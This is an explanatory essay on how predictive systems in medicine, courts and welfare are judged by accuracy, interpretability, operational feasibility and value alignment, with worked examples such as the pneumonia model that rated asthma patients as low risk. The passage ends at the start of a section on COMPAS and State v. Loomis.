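# Accuracy, interpretability, feasibility and value alignment as standards for predictive systems that inform decisions about people

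## Accuracy and the three further standards

In decisions about people, a predictive system is software that estimates an unknown or future fact about a person, together with the procedure for using the estimate to inform a decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, schools to find pupils likely to drop out, lenders to judge loan applicants and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places whose courts used a risk assessment tool.

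Developers and buyers judge these systems mostly by accuracy, meaning how well the predictions match what happens. Critics and regulators have pressed for three further standards: interpretability (whether people can follow how the system arrives at its output), operational feasibility (whether the organisation can run the system and act on its predictions), and value alignment (whether the system's objective is what the people involved have reason to want). People disagree about whether these standards add anything to accuracy, and about what should happen when they conflict with it.

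### From records to a decision

Developers start with records of people whose outcomes they already know. They choose a target, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict, such as re-arrest within two years or default on a loan. The target stands in for a goal, what the decision should achieve, and may represent it well or badly. Developers then use a fitting procedure to find a formula, which can be anything from a tally of points to a neural network. The formula turns the other recorded facts into a score that tracks the target in the old records.

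The system computes a score, often a probability, for each new person. The organisation sets a threshold, and the system flags everyone whose score reaches it. A nurse, judge or caseworker sees the flag and decides what to do, within the limits of available staff and money.

Most research effort goes into the formula. Liu and colleagues argue that this focus is misplaced, because introducing a model into such a process is a change of policy. It changes what decision-makers do, and therefore the outcomes, so you cannot tell from the model's accuracy on old data whether the change helped. They also insist on comparing the model with what the organisation would realistically use without it. That is usually staff discretion or a manual rule that ranks people by category, and both have errors and biases of their own.

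### What the accuracy measures count

A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have, a base rate of 5%. Its system has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 sick patients and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly clears 855 of the 950 healthy patients and wrongly flags the other 95, a false positive rate of 10%. Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients have the disease, so a doctor who follows up the flags should expect to find no disease about 70% of the time. The share of flags that are correct, here about 30%, is called the positive predictive value, or PPV.

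Many people find this surprising in a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The figures differ because sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows when the flag appears, while PPV is calculated among flagged patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more clinically relevant for this reason. PPV also depends on the base rate. If half the patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 89%.

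Plain accuracy is the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, which here is 40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A clinic that flagged nobody would be right about 950 patients and score 95%. Plain accuracy therefore favors flagging nobody over using the system, even though the clinic would then miss all 50 cases.

Two other measures, the AUC and calibration, need no threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10% should turn out to have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *A simple, step-by-step guide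 to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but a patient whose real risk is 40% is told it is 4% and doesn't get a biopsy.

### What an error costs

Plain accuracy is a poor guide in the clinic because it counts a missed disease and a needless follow-up as equal losses. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state formally that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising loss when both kinds of error are equally bad. They point out that in criminal sentencing this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Few people would accept this if asked. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024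 machine-learning conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency.

Suppose instead that a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Write C_FN for the cost of a missed case, C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and p for a patient's probability of having the disease. Flagging the patient carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the patient alone carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging becomes the cheaper choice once p passes the threshold

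t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

This holds for a calibrated model; if the probabilities are off, the clinic is in effect using a different threshold without knowing it. The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the threshold they choose. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of high-grade prostate cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They expect this ratio to vary. A patient with school-age children may want a lower threshold, and a patient who dreads invasive procedures may want a higher one. Somebody has to choose the ratio, because data about the disease can't determine it, and an organisation that adopts a default threshold makes that choice implicitly.

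Net benefit builds the same judgement into a measure of performance:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true positives (sick patients flagged), FP the number of false positives (healthy patients flagged) and n the number of people screened. The factor t/(1 − t) works like an exchange rate. At a threshold of 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one case found. If the clinic's system reaches its 80% and 90% at that threshold, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9, or about 0.029. It does as well as an imaginary system that found 29 cases per 1,000 patients and raised no false alarms at all.

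| Policy | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system | 40 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% | 0.029 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Flag everybody | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5% | −0.056 |

Adding up the harm from errors directly gives the same order. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the system totals 10 × 9 + 95 = 185, flagging nobody totals 450 and flagging everybody totals 950. With the same 135 flags, the system beats flagging nobody if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and it beats flagging everybody if a miss is less than about 85 times as bad. So people who disagree quite a lot about how bad a miss is could still agree to use this system. You could not tell this from accuracy or AUC.

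A model with a high AUC can still be only slightly more useful than treating everyone the same way. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In an external validation, which tests a model on people whose records were not used to build it, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had one. The net benefit was 0.44, but the same counts imply that advanced surgery for everyone would have scored about 0.43. The difference is small because almost half the women had a malignant tumour and using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine needless operations for each necessary one. The model still had a higher net benefit than both default policies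 at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians thought reasonable.

ADNEX also underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more malignancies than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, calibration improved but plain accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. Because plain accuracy can fall when predictions become better calibrated, it is a poor guide to which system to use.

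### The case for accuracy alone

These objections apply to one way of counting. The serious case for accuracy concerns whether experts or statistical rules predict better. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the two when both have the same facts and only a few outcomes are possible.

The earliest comparison Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many were in a prisoner's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,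 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the full sample as 3,000 parolees and compare the tally with prison psychiatrists' forecasts. By their account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole but markedly worse at predicting failure, and left a sizable share of cases undecided.

Another early study compared college counsellors' predictions with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

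By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and in every one the statistical method equalled or beat the experts. Grove and Meehl later counted 136. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant something like a hit rate of 60% against 50%. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. Experience and professional training made little difference. The formula's average advantage was modest, about 10% according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than mental health practitioners. Grove and Meehl add that a formula usually costs less than an expert, so it should be preferred when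 the two are equally accurate.

From here, it is easy to conclude that accuracy should be the only standard. If the rule predicts at least as well as the expert, then an expert who overrides it on a hunch will on average make more mistakes, and other people will bear the consequences. Delaying the rule until staff understand it or feel comfortable with it means accepting those mistakes in the meantime. Meehl also considered the expert who sees something that the rule has missed. His example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. An expert who knows about the leg will predict better than the rule. Meehl accepted this, but proposed counting how often experts are right when they announce an exception and trusting them to that extent, which is why his book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word."

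Medicine offers less support than psychology does. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement in the same patients, with 46 comparisons in all. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases. The rule never both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients. Sanders and colleagues suspect that where the two differed, they were mostly using different thresholds. For example, in one study of over 8,000 emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the rule caught 96% of the clots and the doctors 71%, but the rule cleared only 24% of patients and the doctors 67%. Which did better depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan, and a tally of wins and losses hides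 that judgement. A weakness of the review is that 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, though some of that bias probably favoured the rules.

### How the scoring favours the rule

Recht accepts Meehl's record and asks why it is so lopsided. His answer is that the terms of the contest come close to deciding it. Sort people into groups with identical recorded data, and let q be the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. Give each prediction p a penalty S(p, y), where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and judge the forecaster by the average penalty. Everyone in the group looks the same on paper, so everyone in it must get the same prediction, and the group's average penalty is

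q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The prediction that minimizes the average penalty depends only on q and the choice of penalty. Under the Brier score, where the penalty is (p − y)², the best prediction is q itself, the rate of the outcome among people with the same data.

Suppose 30 of 100 people with the same record have the outcome. A forecaster who gives each of them a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21. An expert who labels 30 of them as certain cases, but has no real knowledge beyond the record, will on average be wrong about 42 people and have a penalty of 0.42. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once the parties agree to score by averages, the best strategy is to predict with averages.

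Recht's claim that the game is rigged is a little too strong. The proof concerns the best rule in hindsight. A rule in use has to estimate q from earlier cases, and it becomes inaccurate when the population changes, which Recht considers the most worrying practical weakness of these systems. The proof also assumes that the experts and the formula have the same data. In most of the 136 studies the experts had more, and they could in principle have used the extra facts to divide the groups further and predict better than the formula, but they seldom did. No scoring rule guaranteed that result, so this part of Meehl's finding is a discovery about human judgement.

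Recht's analysis does weaken the case for judging predictive systems by accuracy alone. Meehl's result applies when a question has a short list of possible answers, someone has put the relevant facts into machine-readable form, and success is measured on average. It doesn't show whether the list of answers was the right one, or account for benefits that a family doctor or trial judge weighs but no database records. Recht adds that staff who make many decisions this way lose expertise as they defer to the system, tire of its prompts and grow complacent. The effect on a single case also matters more to the person concerned than the average does. Meehl never proposed doing without clinicians, and he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

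### Interpretability, feasibility and alignment

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into a score. Burgess's tally of 21 factors is about as interpretable as a model can be. A post-hoc explanation of a model's output comes from a separate method applied after the model is built, usually because nobody can follow the model itself. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) builds on three tests from earlier work: the model should capture real relationships in the data, the explanation should describe the model faithfully, and the explanation should be relevant to its audience.

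The audiences want different things. A nurse wants to know whether the score already reflects what is obvious at the bedside. A developer wants to find faults. A person affected by a decision wants grounds to challenge it. The paper argues that even a faithful description of the system can be useless for that purpose if it leaves out the norms behind it. A defendant who learns that two missed appointments raised the score still does not know why missed appointments should count.

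Operational feasibility is whether an organisation can run the system correctly and act on its output with the staff, time, data and services it has. It matters first to managers and front-line staff, and through them to the people flagged, who gain nothing if nobody follows up. If the clinic has 50 follow-up appointments for its 135 flags and hands them out at random among the flagged, it will find about 15 of the 50 cases, a sensitivity of 30% compared with the model's 80%. Staff may also decline to use the output. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen caseworkers got access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but they largely ignored it.

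The net benefit calculation can include some of the burden of using a system. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find a single case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the clinic's staff answer 100, the system's net benefit falls from 0.029 to 0.019. If they answer 30 because collecting the data is so burdensome, the net benefit falls below zero, and the clinic does better without the system. Liu and colleagues consider a broader total cost of ownership, which includes building or buying the model, maintaining it, and whatever else the organisation could have done with the money.

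Value alignment is agreement between what a system predicts and optimises and what its stakeholders have reason to want from the decision. Stakeholders include the people who run the system, those who use its output and those it makes predictions about. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly define value alignment as compliance with the collective values of stakeholders and communities. But they include interpretability in it, since people want interpretability for the sake of things like fairness and accountability. They also treat whether the predicted outcome matches the one that matters for the decision as a separate question of validity, which comes first. Their example is a model that predicts re-arrest when the court cares about reoffending. If the police arrest some groups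 more readily than others for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be quite wrong about who commits crimes.

Choosing a target is rarely a purely technical matter, because it determines what counts as success for the system, and stakeholders may want different things from the same decision. The choice therefore also belongs under value alignment. There is still a case for keeping validity separate, since a bad proxy is a mistake even when judged by the goals of the people who chose it.

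### Three claims about how the standards relate to accuracy

People who defend the further standards may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

One claim is that the three further standards are a means to accuracy in use, meaning how often the nurse or judge decides well with the system's help. A model that is worse on its own may serve them better. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, collects the research on this. People who understand where a model tends to fail can correct it there, and an update that makes a model more accurate can worsen the joint performance of model and user if it introduces errors in cases where users had learned to rely on it. But the claim is empirical and can fail. Fazelpour also cites experiments in which post-hoc explanations made experts less vigilant, and one in which people lost trust in a prediction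 when they saw that it came from a simple decision tree. Testing the claim requires comparing people's decisions with and without the feature in question, rather than testing the model alone.

A second claim is that the standards are requirements in their own right. On this view, a person who loses a benefit or stays in jail is owed an intelligible reason even if giving it improves no prediction. Some critics go further and hold that such systems are illegitimate by default. Value alignment also has a more practical argument behind it. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient will do badly even with treatment. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patients do badly, and the prediction comes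 true. Because the predictions are accurate, evaluators would have to examine what happened to the patients to find the harm, and better measurement of accuracy would not expose it.

The remaining claim is that an organisation may give up some accuracy to satisfy another standard. Fazelpour quotes Babic and colleagues, who would accept a less accurate but interpretable model when a hospital allocates scarce resources, as "the price we pay for procedural fairness", and contrasts them with the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation in health care. Both positions assume that requiring interpretability reduces accuracy. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can never improve the best available fit to the data, but it may not worsen it either, since many different models often fit about equally well. Whether it does in practice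 is in dispute. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for instance, found an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an interpretable one. Even that gap is hard to weigh, because AUC doesn't measure how many more cases a clinic would miss at its own threshold, or whether staff would catch those cases anyway because they could see how the interpretable model produced its score.

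## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987 and cost over $3 billion to treat. In the 1990s a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University studied whether a model could identify patients who would do just as well at home. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and spare people with mild pneumonia a hospital stay.

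*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building such a model. The researchers had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers fitted the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352 by counting deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the 30% rated safest by each model died. The models' error rates never differed by more than one percentage point, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Cooper and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference between logistic regression (a weighted sum of the facts, converted to a probability) and another method would take at least 27,000 patients,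 and about 450,000 on average.

One of the eight methods was a program that searches records for if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had tuned it by making the error of rating a patient low risk count for more than the error of rating one high risk. With equal weights, the rules were right about 90% of the test patients, but only because they rated 99% of them low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. With a weight of 30 to 1, accuracy fell to 45%. That version rated 35% of patients low risk, and 1% of those died, about the rate the project's doctors had asked for.

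Neither paper mentions the finding that later made the project well known. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had been on the original team, described it two decades later. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a doctor who followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed a hospital.

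### Why the records favoured asthma patients

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

The trouble was that the models estimated one probability and the doctors needed another. The models estimated

P(death | the patient's record, the care hospitals actually gave),

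while the decision depended on

P(death | the patient's record, treatment at home).

The team knew about this gap, because everyone in the data had been in hospital. To address it, both papers from the 1990s state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This may be reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old, but it was badly wrong for asthma patients, whose risk was low because of the care that the model might lead doctors to withhold.

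Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the error, because the test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also died less often. A model that had learned this pattern would have scored slightly better. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given the right data, but Cooper and colleagues considered that unethical. They instead proposed randomly giving doctors access to the model, and called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful decision aid.

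Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and could have dealt with it by, for example, retraining them without asthma patients. But the team worried that there might be other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network would rate them as low risk. You can test an opaque model for the asthma fault by changing the asthma entry in a record and seeing how the score changes, but you can only run such a test for a fault you already suspect. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but the team could correct it by hand.

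Caruana and colleagues cite two estimates of the accuracy given up by choosing logistic regression over the neural network: an AUC of 0.77 against 0.86 on one dataset, and a gap of only about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap is somewhat misleading. It comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when fitted on 800 patients but 0.774 when fitted on 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues thought the way it selected variables might explain the drop. On the same test, the if-then rules scored 0.851 and the best network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

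### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable, a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the model adds up separate contributions on that scale. The constant b₀ sets the average level of risk. Each fᵢ is a curve that gives the contribution of one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives what two facts contribute together beyond their separate effects. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

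The fitting procedure first builds the single-fact curves from many small decision trees. It then ranks the possible pairs of facts by how much they reduce the remaining errors, and keeps the best. For pneumonia it kept ten of 1,035 pairs, which gave a model with 56 terms. Each single-fact term can be plotted as a curve and each pair as a heat map.

The height of a curve at the patient's value on the horizontal axis is the amount added to the log odds, so a height above zero raises the risk and one below zero lowers it. The age curve is at about −0.27 for adults under 50 and +0.35 at age 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. An average risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. An 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other terms are all zero, has log odds of at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30%. A 40-year-old whose other terms are all zero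 has log odds of −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47, or a risk of about 8%.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not bias the predictions overall, because every curve averages zero over the training patients. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk, which can't be estimated from these records because nobody in them was treated at home. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model, by contrast, may change the shape of other curves, because features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, can account for part of the same pattern.

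The curves also showed problems that the original team had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because such patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the database contained no heart rates in that range. The people who compiled it had coded all normal values as zero.

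Other features are harder to interpret. Risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the second jump may also be an artefact. They warn against reading the curves as causal. A reader can see how the model uses age without knowing why age and death are related in that way. Catching the asthma error took outside medical knowledge, and it is less clear what to do about a term like chest pain, because even an expert might not be sure of the right answer.

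On pneumonia, the additive models did at least as well as opaque models such as random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow. The additive models did about as well as the opaque ones on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
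| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single facts only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The models differ little in accuracy on the pneumonia data. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from its handling of measurements such as age, which doctors had divided into bands for the logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The comparison did not include neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the additive model as equal to the best networks the team had trained on the same data years earlier.

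The readmission model is harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody is going to inspect them all. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that matter most for a given patient, such as 19 inpatient stays in the past year. This helps a doctor understand one prediction, but it is much less useful for finding another misleading pattern like the asthma rule, which might be in a term that nobody inspects.

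### Whether readability has a price

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts like the pneumonia records, where Rudin argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. One example is a three-rule model that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage on images, but holds that developers can build in some interpretability without losing that advantage.

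Rudin also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset, because this leaves out the gains from correcting the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and fixing these improved the predictions by much more. The most accurate models in the end were simple.

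There is a general reason to expect accurate readable models. Let L(h) be the prediction error of a model h, let h* be the model with the smallest error, and let ε be a loss too small to matter. Fazelpour defines the set of accurate models as

{h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}.

This set is often large, and its members can work in very different ways. It is therefore likely to include a readable model, which developers could use with little or no loss of accuracy. This isn't guaranteed, so developers still have to look for one, and if there is none, interpretability requires a larger loss. Someone also has to choose ε, and a loss that is negligible to a developer may mean several missed cases a year for a hospital.

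The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies. On the readmission task, logistic regression was about 0.03 behind the boosted trees in AUC, while the additive model was level with them. In the 2026 comparison from the previous section, the gap between an opaque and an interpretable model was 0.017. The loss therefore depends a lot on which models you are willing to call interpretable. The additive model avoided a loss on readmission partly by growing to thousands of terms, which made it harder to read.

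Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, think that people are too quick to treat the matter as a moral dilemma. They argue that a real trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them. Once the purpose and setting of a model are clear, they say, either some model meets both aims or one option is better purely as a way of getting at the truth. The pneumonia data fit the first possibility quite well. The second seems less secure, because whether a gap of 0.017 in AUC is worth accepting depends on how many patients it affects and on how bad a missed case is, which is a value judgement.

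Fazelpour argues that even when a readable model is less accurate, the decisions made with it may not be. For example, the asthma correction probably makes the model less accurate on the hospital records but a better guide to who can safely go home. A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions if doctors can read it and correct its errors. Similarly, research on teams suggests that the best group need not include the best individual, because members with the same weaknesses can't correct one another.

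### The medical case for accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposing view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. London thinks they should be able to use predictive models on the same basis. If the readable model is less accurate, its extra errors harm patients, and there are other ways to make a model safe, such as checking its accuracy on varied groups of patients.

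In their 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues estimated how much money accurate pneumonia predictions could save. Of the 686 test patients, doctors had treated 280 at home, of whom five had a dire outcome. The best neural network would have sent 394 home, of whom five also had a dire outcome. The same reduction in admissions across American emergency departments would have saved about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars, or about $89 million for each percentage point. They concluded that even small improvements in prediction matter when a disease is this common.

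But 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home. That assumption failed for asthma patients. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call their results preliminary. They also cite better evidence from a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

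Checking a model on varied patients, as London suggests, would have caught the asthma error only if some hospitals treated asthma patients differently. If every hospital sent them to intensive care, asthma would have looked protective in every new dataset. The comparison with aspirin also requires evidence that the pneumonia records lacked. Drug trials compare people who take the drug with people who don't, but the records included no patients who had been sent home.

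Even so, rejecting an accurate system because nobody can follow its reasoning could lead to avoidable deaths. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. If a gap that large held for real patients, it would outweigh any plausible benefit of readability. However, the study compared the system with physicians, and a hospital choosing between an opaque system and a readable one would need to know how much their accuracy differs.

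In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reply to the accuracy-first view. They argue that patients benefit from a model only through what doctors and patients do with its output. Doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand, or may misapply it, in which case its extra accuracy doesn't help patients. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that preferring the more accurate opaque system could harm patients. Their conclusion depends on how people behave, and would be wrong if interpretable models didn't help their users.

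### Experiments on readable models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments to test this, registering their hypotheses in advance. Across the experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two facts about an apartment, its number of bathrooms and its floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula with its weights, and the other half saw only its output. A fifth group had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so the four groups with a model got the same advice and differed only in what they were shown about the model.

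After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the formula of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following it would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely than others to correct the model's mistake.

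The second experiment used prices typical of the whole country and got much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This suggested that the formula had been distracting people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment tested this by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. Participants who saw the formula were again worse at catching the mistakes when they had no note, but the note practically eliminated the difference.

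The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a doctor who knows the patient might do better. The experiments still give reason to doubt that staff will catch a model's errors because they can see how it works. They are less relevant to the pneumonia project, where researchers with medical knowledge and plenty of time examined the rules before the model affected any patient. For staff who have to judge a prediction during a shift, the fourth experiment suggests that a warning that the patient is unusual may be more useful than seeing the model's formula.

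## Reoffending scores in American courts and Dutch probation

The pneumonia researchers could examine their models because they had built them. Defendants usually have no part in building the score used on them or in entering the answers it is calculated from, and they may lose their freedom because of a mistake at either stage. Outsiders can look for such mistakes more easily in some systems than in others. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula the company keeps secret. Dutch probation officers used OxRec, whose developers at the University of Oxford published its formula.

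### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant. An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire using criminal records and an interview, and the software returns scores for several risks. The general score is for the risk of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and others cover violent offences and misconduct before trial. Researchers usually test these scores against new arrests or charges, which are an imperfect record of who commits crimes.

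The scores run from 1 to 10 and compare a person with a reference group. An 8 means that the person's result would fall in the eighth tenth of that group, ranked from lowest to highest risk, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The probability of reoffending that corresponds to an 8 depends on who is in the group, so a judge who sees only the score can't work it out.

### State v. Loomis

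In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with being the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included high COMPAS scores for all three risks. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

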